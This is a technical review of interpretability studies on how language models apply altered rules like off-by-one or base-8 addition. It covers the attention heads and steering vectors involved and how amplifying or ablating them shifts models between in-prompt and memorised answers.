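Tests of a model's answers can cover only some of the possible rules and inputs. Inspecting its internal computation may reveal whether it uses the same procedure beyond the tested cases. Ye, Jia and Ren did this for off-by-one addition, a demonstrated rule, by ablating selected attention heads as described earlier. If the model returns to the default answer, it needed those heads to apply the altered rule. They also replaced the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads. If that has little effect, general damage to the model cannot explain the return to the default answer.

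A head can be necessary even when the procedure it belongs to is incorrect. The heads that Ye, Jia and Ren found for off-by-one addition also contribute to base-8 addition. Off-by-one addition requires only adding a constant, but in base 8 the model must add 2 or 20 only when the relevant column carries. A component that serves several altered rules may therefore be part of a shortcut in some of them. Ye, Jia and Ren warn that accuracy can hide a flawed procedure. They also say that the heads they identified do not fully account for the model's behavior, and they leave the role of the MLP layers to future work.

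A mechanism found on one group of inputs may not operate on others. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compared how Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, solves ordinary base-10 addition problems with different numbers of digits, and reports that the model does not use a single general algorithm. If this is true even of the default rule, a researcher who finds how a model adds two-digit numbers in base 8 cannot assume that it adds four-digit numbers the same way.

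A more convincing internal test for a stated rule would trace the rule's content from the prompt to the answer. A researcher could run the model on two prompts that differ only in whether a king counts as 5 or 7. If copying an attention head's output from the run with 7 into the run with 5 makes the model use 7, that output carries information about the stated value. Repeating this with values that did not appear in training would be the internal counterpart of a held-out rule test.

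## What happens when the attention heads that carry an altered rule are removed?

Off-by-one addition is a rule shown through examples. Given 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model can answer 3+3=? with 7, following the rule, or with the ordinary sum, 6. Ye and colleagues traced the answer 7 to a small set of attention heads, then removed some of them to see whether the model would go back to answering 6.

The researchers first tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples. Most of the internal analysis uses single-digit sums and Gemma-2 9B, which has 672 attention heads (42 layers of 16). It was right 33% of the time after four examples and 86% after sixteen. Because computing power was limited, the researchers searched for the heads that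 carry the altered rule with four examples and tested them with sixteen.

### Tracing the answer back through the network

The search method, *path patching*, compares two prompts that differ only in their example answers. The ordinary prompt has 1+1=2 and 2+2=4, the off-by-one prompt has 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and both end in 3+3=. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
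2. Run the off-by-one prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the ordinary prompt.
3. Let this change reach only one chosen target, such as the final logits or a later head, and record the target's new value.
4. Put that value into the off-by-one run and measure how far the model moves from 7 back toward 6.

Without the restriction in step 3, the change would spread through every later layer, and the researchers would not be able to tell whether a head affects the answer directly or through other heads.

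To measure the movement, Ye and colleagues define $F$ as the logit for 6 minus the logit for 7, so a positive $F$ favours ordinary addition. If $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the model after the replacement, the *relative logit difference* is

$$r = \frac{F(M', x_{\text{off}}) - F(M, x_{\text{off}})}{F(M, x_{\text{off}}) - F(M, x_{\text{ord}})},$$

where $x_{\text{off}}$ is the off-by-one prompt and $x_{\text{ord}}$ the ordinary one. If $r$ is 0, the replacement changed nothing. If it is −100%, the model now favours 6 as strongly as it does on the ordinary prompt.

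In one set of measurements, $F$ was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. A replacement that raised $F$ on off-by-one prompts from −1.26 to 2.96 would have an $r$ of (2.96 + 1.26) / (−1.26 − 7.17), or −50%. The preferred answer changes when $F$ crosses zero, at an $r$ of about −15%, so replacing a head can change the answer even if its $r$ is modest.

### Three groups of heads

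With the final logits as the target, ten heads had an effect larger than 2%. Four of them, which Ye and colleagues call *consolidation heads*, are in the last two layers and attend mainly to the current token and to the marker at the start of the text. Attention to that marker usually has little effect, so these heads probably work on information that is already at the current token. The other six, the *function induction heads*, are in layers 25 to 39. At the final equals sign, they attend to the answers of the earlier examples, such as the 3 in 1+1=3.

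The researchers then used the function induction heads as the target and found eight more heads. These *previous-token heads* attend from each example answer to the equals sign just before it. The three groups contain 18 heads in total, less than 3% of all heads.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the groups work together as follows. At the equals sign in 1+1=, early layers have already made 2 the likely next token, but the prompt continues with 3. The previous-token heads carry information from the equals sign to the 3, where the residual stream can reflect the mismatch. At the end of the prompt, the function induction heads pick up this information and add a signal for "one more" to a residual stream that already makes 6 the likely answer. The consolidation heads affect the final balance between 6 and 7.

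This arrangement resembles an *induction head*, a known mechanism for copying tokens. If "Llama 0" appears in a text, an induction head makes "0" more probable the next time "Llama" appears. The function induction heads retrieve an operation instead of a token.

To check the order of the steps, the researchers converted the residual stream into logits after each layer, as if the network ended there. The logits for the two prompts were similar until about layer 25 and then diverged. After layer 38, the logits for the off-by-one prompt shifted sharply toward 7. This is consistent with the model adding normally first and adjusting the sum later.

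Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, found a similar order for another kind of demonstrated rule. In one of their tasks, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, after seeing examples that used the labels "cat" and "dog" in place of "true" and "false". They took a question that the model answered with "true" under the usual labels and a different question that it answered with "dog" under the new ones. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second. If the stream held the answer itself and later layers chose the word for it, the second run should give "cat".

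In Gemma-7B, copying the stream at layers 18 to 20 gave this result at least 70% of the time for nearly all label sets. Copying it at earlier layers mostly left the answer as "dog", and copying it at later layers increasingly produced "true". The model therefore seems to solve the usual task first and then apply the new labels. However, the new labels all appear in the examples, so the model could simply be copying them in the second step, which is not enough for off-by-one addition.

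### Removing the heads

Ye and colleagues removed the six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from the matching ordinary prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Removing six randomly chosen heads changed little.

With the heads removed, the model went back to giving ordinary sums. This is more informative than the fall in accuracy because it shows that the model could still add correctly and had lost only the adjustment required by the altered rule.

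On ordinary prompts, the same heads slightly favour the ordinary answer, so inserting their outputs from those prompts could have pushed the model toward 6 as well as removing the push toward 7. Setting the outputs to zero adds no such push, and it gave the same results. Removing the previous-token heads also restored the ordinary answers almost completely, for both off-by-one and off-by-two addition.

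These results show that the model needs the 18 heads, but those heads may not be enough to produce the answer. When the researchers kept the 18 and knocked out the components outside the circuit, $F$ was 0.56. They describe this as recovering 78.4% of the model's performance, because 0.56 is 78.4% of the way from 7.17 to −1.26. But a positive $F$ means the reduced model still slightly favoured 6, the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, or an $F$ of about −0.3, which barely favours 7. In an earlier analysis, some MLP layers also had large effects. The heads may supply the instruction to add one while later MLPs carry it out.

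### Adding the heads' output to an unrelated prompt

Removing the heads shows that they matter, but not what they contribute. To find that out, the researchers used prompts such as 2=2, 3=?, where the natural answer is 3. They took the function induction heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts and added them to the residual stream at the final equals sign. For each input from 0 to 9, they recorded the change in every digit's logit. If the heads carry "+1", the logit for 4 should rise when the input is 3.

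The test covered the six function induction heads and three others whose effects had been between 1% and 2%. Together, the nine heads favoured $x+1$ for an input $x$, but no single head produced this whole effect. Head 7 in layer 39 raised the logit for $x+1$, and head 1 in layer 32 raised the logits for all digits greater than $x$. Head 9 in layer 24 lowered the logit for $x$, and head 6 in layer 28 lowered the logit for $x-1$.

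The heads' effects also depend on the examples. When Ye and colleagues took the outputs from prompts with offsets of −2, −1 or 2, the effects of several heads changed to suit the new offset. Head 13 in layer 25, for example, had its strongest effect for offsets of 2 and −2. Others, such as head 9 in layer 24, lowered $x$ whatever the offset. The changes are evidence against a memorised variant, since a fixed "+1" would not change with the prompt. This evidence covers only small offsets, though. Gemma's accuracy generally fell as offsets grew, but it handled offsets of ±10 well, perhaps because it processes numbers one digit at a time and usually only the tens digit has to change.

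Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, also traced a demonstrated "add k" rule to a few attention heads. Their prompts contain pairs such as 5→8 and 1→4, with no ordinary sum to override, so their results concern learning a function from examples rather than replacing a default rule.

The addition test is not a way of making a model follow rules, because a fixed set of outputs supplies the same mapping regardless of the prompt, even though the model originally derived that mapping from examples. In 2=2, 3=?, the prompt shows that the output equals the input, but the inserted outputs still push toward 4. The researchers also measured changes in logits, which may be too small to change the answer.

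*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes attempts to transfer one demonstrated task to another prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Replacing activations at one position never transferred the task, in any of 28 layers, even though the researchers could identify the task from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. Replacing them at the output tokens of all the examples at once worked 96% of the time, but only about 30% of the way through the network and only between tasks with compatible output formats. These findings are compatible with the off-by-one result, because shifting the logits of digits is a much smaller change than switching tasks. However, they mean that a failure to transfer a rule from one position is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

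In the addition test, the consolidation heads together unexpectedly raised $x$ and lowered $x+1$, the opposite of what the function induction heads do. Evidently, some of the heads that matter for an altered rule work against it. Ye and colleagues do not fully understand why the consolidation heads have this effect.

### Other tasks and other models

The researchers then removed the same six heads while Gemma-2 9B worked on four other demonstrated rules:

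- In off-by-two addition, 4+3=9.
- In shifted multiple choice, the answer is the letter after the correct one, so B becomes C. The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.
- In a Caesar cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of two, c becomes e.
- In base-8 addition, 25+16=43.

In each case, accuracy under the altered rule fell and default answers became more common. Removing the six heads still left accuracy at 12% on shifted multiple choice and 36% on the cipher. Removing the three weaker heads as well brought both to about zero, which suggests that those three matter more for letters than for numbers.

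This is good evidence that the heads are not specific to sums that are off by one. It does not establish that they handle altered rules in general, because all four tasks involve small shifts and the model could do some of them only in limited versions. For example, it could handle cipher shifts from −2 to 3 and the shift of 13 that is common online, but not most others. Because the tasks share heads, Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to stop a model from repeating falsehoods in its prompt could also damage useful abilities, such as solving ciphers.

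They repeated the search in three other models and found all three groups each time:

| Model | Previous-token heads | Function induction heads | Consolidation heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral-v0.1 7B | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Removing the function induction heads made all three additional models return to ordinary addition. The match was imperfect because the consolidation heads in Mistral had weak effects, and the combined effect of the function induction heads in Llama-2 was closer to adding 2 than adding 1. Llama-2 was right on only 6% of single-digit problems, so removing the heads could not lower its accuracy much. The evidence from Llama-3 is stronger because that model does the task well.

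### Where base-8 answers go wrong

The most direct evidence of a shortcut comes from base-8 addition. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B on three cases, with 100 prompts per case and 32 examples per prompt. They recorded which digits of the base-10 sum the model changed. All the answers had two digits, so only the units column could carry. Correct answers are in bold.

| Case | Example | Base-10 sum → base-8 sum | Neither digit changed | Units only | Second digit only | Both |
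|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 60+16 | 76 → 76 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Units add up to 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 → 50 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| Units add up to 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 → 43 | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

The counts in the last row add up to 97, so three answers fit none of the columns. Gemma was right 93% of the time when the base-10 sum was also the correct answer, and 16% and 14% of the time when it was not. Occasional mistakes in base-8 addition would not produce such a large difference.

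The middle row, where the units add up to 8 or 9, is the most informative. The base-10 sum then ends in a digit that does not exist in base 8. The model left that digit in place in 84 of the 100 answers, even though none of the 32 examples could have contained it.

An overall score would hide most of this. If all pairs of two-digit base-8 numerals with two-digit sums are equally likely, the three cases make up 64%, 17% and 19% of the problems, and Gemma's rates would give it an overall accuracy of about 65%. A model that ignored the examples and always added in base 10 would score 64%.

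Gemma responded to the examples a little, making some change in 32% of the answers in the middle row, compared with 7% where no change was needed. But it had not learned when to make the change. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a simple adjustment such as "add 2" from examples but struggles to learn the condition for using it. Here the model usually kept the default rule and sometimes adjusted the answer, whereas the shortcut in the prompts that GPT-4 wrote was to always add 2 or 22.

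After the six heads were removed, the model gave the base-10 sum in all 300 prompts. Accuracy fell to zero in the two cases with a carry but rose from 93% to 100% in the case without one, because the heads had caused the wrong adjustments as well as the right ones. The loss in accuracy from removing them therefore depends on how many of the test sums involve a carry.

A small experiment in the same study also shows how accuracy can mislead. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on an equal mix of ordinary and off-by-two addition, with five examples in each prompt. It scored 16% on ordinary addition and 11% on off-by-two, but 76% on off-by-one, which was not in its training data. It seems to have learned the average of the two rules. A held-out rule test that used only off-by-one addition would have made the model seem good at following rules, when it was mostly ignoring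 the examples.

### Would a stated rule depend on the same heads?

These experiments don't show that the function induction heads help with a rule stated in words. The proposed mechanism depends on example answers that differ from the expected ones. If a prompt includes the rule "every sum is one more than usual" but no examples, the previous-token heads would have no mismatch to pass on. The function induction heads might still receive the rule in another way, or different heads might apply it.

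Experiments with ordinary tasks suggest that it could matter whether a rule is stated or demonstrated. Davidson and colleagues found that the most important heads for instructions had much smaller individual effects than those for examples, which implies that following instructions involves more of the network. Heads identified from examples were also less useful for instructions than heads identified from instructions were for examples. If altered rules behave the same way, a model might still largely apply a stated rule after six heads are removed. But the method Davidson and colleagues used may find a different kind of head from those that carry altered rules. In Llama-2, Ye and colleagues found that their function induction heads, which are in the last few layers, did not overlap with the heads that earlier work with this method had found for demonstrated tasks, all before layer 20.

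*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes "lexical task heads" that are active under more than one style of prompt. To test them, the researchers copy the heads' activations from one kind of prompt into another that lacks information about the task and measure the change in accuracy. A gain would show that the heads can supply the missing information. But a head that identifies a familiar task, such as naming capitals, might not help a model replace a familiar rule with an unfamiliar one.

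Two newer studies come closer to testing stated rules. In *Test, then Route* (2026), the prompt gives a rule in words, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Because the words and the examples agree, a model could get the right answer from either. The threshold is always 5, so the task also does not test whether changing the threshold changes the model's answer.

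*From Copying to Composition* (2026) separates the two sources of information better. Each prompt defines endings for four features of invented words and shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must produce the fourth. In the printed example, following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a memorised mapping would not help. The researchers also replace the model's internal representation of one feature with that of its alternative, to see whether the answer changes accordingly. This tests whether the model uses the definitions, but invented words have no default endings. Neither study therefore shows what happens inside a model when a stated rule contradicts one it already knows.

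A more direct test would be to state the off-by-one rule in words, without examples, and remove the six function induction heads from a model that otherwise applies the rule. If the model went back to ordinary sums, and removing random heads did not have this effect, the stated and demonstrated rules would share a mechanism. If it kept adding one, the off-by-one circuit would be specific to examples.

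Strengthening the heads would also not necessarily improve accuracy, because a model can depend on a component that is already working at the right strength. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect is already closer to adding 2 than adding 1, so strengthening them could make the answers worse. In base 8, strengthening them might correct more of the sums that carry, but it could also change more of the answers that were already right.

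## Can amplifying attention heads push a model toward the stated version?

If a model reads an altered rule but gives it too little weight, amplifying the attention heads that carry the rule might make the model apply it. Researchers have tested this mainly on single false facts in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", where the model can give the stated answer just by copying it.

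### Two ways to strengthen a head

The factor α that Yu and colleagues applied to a head's value vectors is the same for every token, so it comes out of the sum and scales the head's whole output:

$$h_i' = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\alpha W_V x_j) = \alpha h_i.$$

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, multiplied a single attention weight, the one that the last token $i$ gives to one earlier token $k$:

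$$A_{ik} \leftarrow \alpha A_{ik}, \qquad h_i' = h_i + (\alpha - 1)\,A_{ik} W_O W_V x_k.$$

A head's attention weights normally add up to 1. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight on token $k$ by α after this normalisation, so the other tokens kept their weights. With α = 5, the head adds five times as much from token $k$ as it did before.

Neither operation reverses a head's effect unless α is negative. If a head reads "London" and lowers the logit for London, amplifying it lowers that logit further.

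### Reversing a head that favours the memorised capital

To find heads that affect the choice of capital, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b answered with the capital stated in the prompt and 100 that it answered with the memorised one. They looked for heads that consistently raised the logit of one answer relative to the other, and tried different values of α on these candidates. They kept one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and tested both on all 62,992 prompts.

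Without any change, the model gave the capital in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. Amplifying the in-context head raised the first figure by only about 12 percentage points. Multiplying the memory head's output by a negative number, so that it worked against the memorised answer, raised the first figure to 86% and cut the second to 4%. For example, if a head adds 2 to the logit for Warsaw, multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4.

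Pythia was more likely to keep the memorised capital if the country was common in its training text, and less likely to use the city in the prompt if that city was common. Reversing the memory head removed both effects. Amplifying the in-context head did not, and it hardly helped when the city in the prompt was common.

Part of the gain from reversing the memory head came from a change in the form of the answers. The number that began "The capital of [country] is", like the false sentence in the prompt, rose from 7,961 to 57,440. Yu and colleagues report that 92% of answers with this opening gave the city in the prompt, and suggest that the intervention makes the model copy more from the prompt. Many of the earlier answers contained neither the true capital nor the stated one, such as "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The share of such answers fell from about 31%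 to 10%, which accounts for roughly a third of the gain, so the gain did not come only from replacing true capitals with stated ones.

The memory head is also specific to one subject. When Yu and colleagues converted the main directions in its weights into tokens, many of the tokens were names of places and nationalities. They applied the same changes to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from several domains, without selecting new heads. Answers from the prompt and memorised answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. A head that helps a model accept a false capital may therefore not help with card values.

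### Amplification that restores the true fact

Ortu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, already favoured the false answer (here, "Google") 96% of the time. Two attention heads in its last layers countered this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by raising the logit for "Apple".

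Multiplying these two heads' attention to "Google" by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The change affected only two of the model's 33,264 attention weights on a prompt. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. Changing a few weights can thus have a large effect, but amplifying these heads works against applying an altered rule because it restores what the model learned in training. To favour the stated version, a researcher would have to weaken them. Ablating both in GPT-2 cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, a small gain because true answers were already rare.

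Two studies from 2025 re-examined this work. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the main result and tried a wider range of α in GPT-2:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

At very high values of α, the model mostly gave answers that were neither the true one nor the false one in the prompt. Amplifying randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect up to α = 10, so the result depends on these particular heads.

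Campregher and colleagues then asked whether the heads suppress false statements or copying in general. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false statements, amplifying them should have made little difference. But GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's rate also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

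Much of the apparent return to memorised facts was also copying. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Nintendo" is in "Nintendo DS Lite". At α = 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so about five-sixths of its true answers came from prompts that contained them. Pythia-6.9B depended less on having the answer in the prompt. When the answer was absent, its rate of true answers still rose from about 30% to 40%.

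Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false sentence. The main result held on a corrected set, where amplification raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

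Dotsinski and colleagues also compared amplification with a change of wording. When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. Rewording had about as large an effect as amplification, though the comparison is approximate because the questions came from a separately filtered set of prompts. With both changes, they report 94% true answers, but that figure excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts on which the model gave neither the true answer nor the stated one. Across all prompts, the share of true answers is 64%.

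The word "Redefine" seems to have mattered little. Replacing it with "Verify", "Review" or similar words left GPT-2's rate of true answers between 2% and 6%. GPT-2 therefore seems to be mainly completing a repeated sentence rather than treating the first one as an instruction to adopt a new fact.

The method was also much weaker in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying two heads that favour the true answer raised that answer's share only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the model spreads this function over more heads or whether their search missed the important ones.

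### Heads that change sides

Amplifying a head by a fixed amount works reliably only if the head pushes in the same direction on every prompt, and often it doesn't. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

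Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the effect of removing a head can reverse even when the question stays the same. They tested Gemma-2b on false capitals, using prompts with either a single false sentence or a whole paragraph supporting the falsehood, for example by describing Beijing as the political and cultural centre of France. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer with the single sentence. Removing two of these heads lowered that probability with the paragraph. For head 3 in layer 9, removal raised it by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

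Changes to several heads can also interfere with each other. With the paragraphs, Li and colleagues removed heads whose individual removal raised the probability of the true answer. Removing the best one raised this probability from 0.03 to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently than they did when tested individually.

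Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), is meant to avoid both problems. It first scores each head on a few examples of several types of conflict and keeps only heads that help, or at least do no harm, on every type. Some work when amplified and others when suppressed. It then runs the model on the prompt without any changes and saves the output $h^{(1)}$ of each selected head. In a second run, it adds a multiple of the saved output to the head's current output:

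$$h \leftarrow h + \beta h^{(1)}.$$

For the first head the method changes, this is the same as multiplying the output by 1 + β, because nothing before that head has changed. For later heads, the two operations can differ. If β is −1, for example, the second run subtracts the head's original output, even if earlier changes have altered its current output.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple two-layer model. A second-layer head retrieves a memorised fact and, if it receives a signal from a first-layer head, also copies a word from the prompt. Removing the first-layer head stops the copying but not the retrieval. A method that then removes the second-layer head, because it was originally copying, also removes the fact. JuICE instead subtracts that head's original output, which was mostly the copied word, and leaves the retrieved fact.

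JuICE can push a model toward either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3 8B when the prompt's answer counts as correct. The one-run version selects the same heads but scales their outputs directly. The added instruction tells the model to rely on the prompt and ignore its memory.

| Task | No change | Added instruction | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
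| Questions about a passage with a swapped answer | 18.5% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 35.3% |
| Hate speech endings | 51.2% | 53.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| History of science questions | 72.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Proverb endings | 24.5% | 23.9% | 33.1% | 75.4% |
| Proverb translation | 50.1% | 51.8% | 61.8% | 70.7% |

The largest gain is on proverb endings, the task that Li and colleagues used to select the heads. Average accuracy on the other tasks still rises from 48% to 65%. But on the swapped passages, two runs score only about 2 percentage points higher than with the added instruction. The method also suppresses some heads while amplifying others, so these scores do not measure the effect of amplification alone.

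The proverb task comes closest to a stated rule. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and begins "Better late than". The model has to write "early" instead of "never", the ending it learned in training. However, the instruction contains the required word, so the model can succeed by copying it.

### From copying a fact to computing with a rule

Yu and colleagues paired each country with 247 false capitals. The same change to one attention head generally made the model give whichever capital was in the prompt, so its answers depended on the prompt and were not memorised variants. However, the model could produce these answers just by copying the capital from the prompt.

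In the card game, amplifying a head that copies the 5 from the rule would make "5" more probable as the next token. This helps when the model writes the king's value, but not with the rest of a formula such as 3 × (5 + 1) + 6. If the head promotes "5" equally strongly at every position, the model may write a 5 in the wrong place, or in the solution to a hand with no face card.

A prompt for a base-8 sum contains even less that a head could copy. It can state that the numbers are in base 8, but for 25 + 16 it contains neither the answer, 43, nor the 2 that the model would have to add to the ordinary sum, 41. Amplifying a head might strengthen the information that the sum is in base 8, but other parts of the model would still have to work out which columns carry. Amplification can therefore help only if the model already has a procedure for using that information.

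Amplifying the function induction heads that Ye and colleagues identified may not favour the altered rule. These heads slightly favour the ordinary answer on ordinary prompts, so amplifying them on a prompt that the model has treated as ordinary could reinforce the default.

A brief search found no experiment that amplifies attention heads on an altered rule, whether stated or demonstrated. The card game would be a suitable test. A researcher could look for heads that carry the stated value to the king in the hand, rather than directly to the answer, so that later layers could use it to find a formula. The researcher would choose the heads and α with kings worth 5, then keep both fixed and test kings worth 7 and 12. The test should include a consistent prompt without amplification, randomly chosen heads, and hands with no face card. If amplification produced more formulas that correctly counted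 a king as 7, but also put 7s into formulas for hands with no face card, the heads would be promoting a number from the prompt whether or not the rule applied.

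## Can activation steering make a model apply the stated rule?

Amplification can only strengthen what an attention head already outputs, whereas a steering vector can add information that the model did not take from the prompt. Steering is therefore more flexible, but its results are harder to interpret because the vector itself may supply the altered mapping.

Most steering experiments do not involve counterfactual rules. The closest ones either shift a model between answering from a false statement in the prompt and answering from what it learned in training, or steer it to judge arguments by their logic rather than by how believable their conclusions are.

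### Building a vector and adding it

The usual method, *difference of means*, needs two sets of prompts that differ in some property. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x \in D_1} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{x \in D_2} h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the stream for prompt $x$, and $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. Features that vary in the same way within both sets tend to cancel out. Systematic differences between the sets remain, including any that the researcher did not intend.

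To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the stream on a new prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r.$$

A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the other way. The researcher can also *project out* the direction. If $\hat r = r/\lVert r \rVert$ is the vector scaled to length 1, this operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r.$$

The number $\hat r^\top h$ measures how far the stream extends in the direction of $r$. Suppose it is 2 on some prompt and $r$ has length 4. Adding $r$ with α = 0.5 raises the number to 4, while projecting out the direction sets it to 0. A third operation sets it to a chosen constant $c$, whatever it was before:

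$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r.$$

The steering vector and its strength normally stay the same for every prompt, which is useful for testing whether the model follows the stated rule. If the model answers correctly with the same vector both when a king counts as 5 and when it counts as 7, it must be getting the value from the prompt.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

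In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that shifts a model from recalling answers to working them out. Their reasoning questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM. Their recall questions included trivia from PopQA and Chinese humanities questions from C-Eval. They divided MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, between the two sets by having GPT-4o give each question a reasoning score from 0 to 1.

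The difference of means separated the two sets in four base models, which had no instruction training. The researchers then steered each model toward reasoning on the reasoning questions and toward recall on the others. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

| Benchmark | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Mistral-v0.3 7B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
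| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, recall | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell. Most of the large gains were on MMLU-Pro, while gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. However, the researchers tuned the size of α on validation sets and chose its sign according to the type of question, so someone must decide in advance whether a question calls for reasoning.

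Hong and colleagues also tested steering on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering toward the side that matched the score raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not fall because the model had answered every question wrongly before steering, and guessing among the ten options would have reached about 10%.

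Hong and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and makes 50 versions of each, mainly by changing the numbers. Steering toward reasoning improved all four models on both benchmarks. Steering toward recall lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, and weak steering toward recall slightly raised GSM8K scores. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly memorized it.

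This is reasonable evidence that the vector helps with new versions of familiar problems. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers, but all 5,000 problems still use ordinary arithmetic, so a model that solves them has applied the default rule to new inputs. A vector that strengthens ordinary arithmetic might have no effect on base-8 addition, or it might make the model more likely to add in base 10.

The direction was also not designed to separate the default rule from an altered one. The scoring instructions for GPT-4o add 0.5 to a question's score if the question contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation step. A question asking for 25 + 16 would therefore score at least 0.8 in either base 10 or base 8, and both versions would count as reasoning.

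### What do reasoning directions respond to?

Given these instructions, the direction may also partly track numbers and mathematical vocabulary. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 400 mathematics and trivia questions of roughly matched length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 96%, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to tell the two sets apart.

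Nabi also compared this model with a public version that had further RL training. The two sets remained almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding the old vector to the further-trained model would therefore move the stream along the new direction by only about 45% of the vector's length. This is a good reason to rebuild a steering vector after further training, although the study doesn't show that the old vector would stop working, because Nabi steered neither model and examined only one training run.

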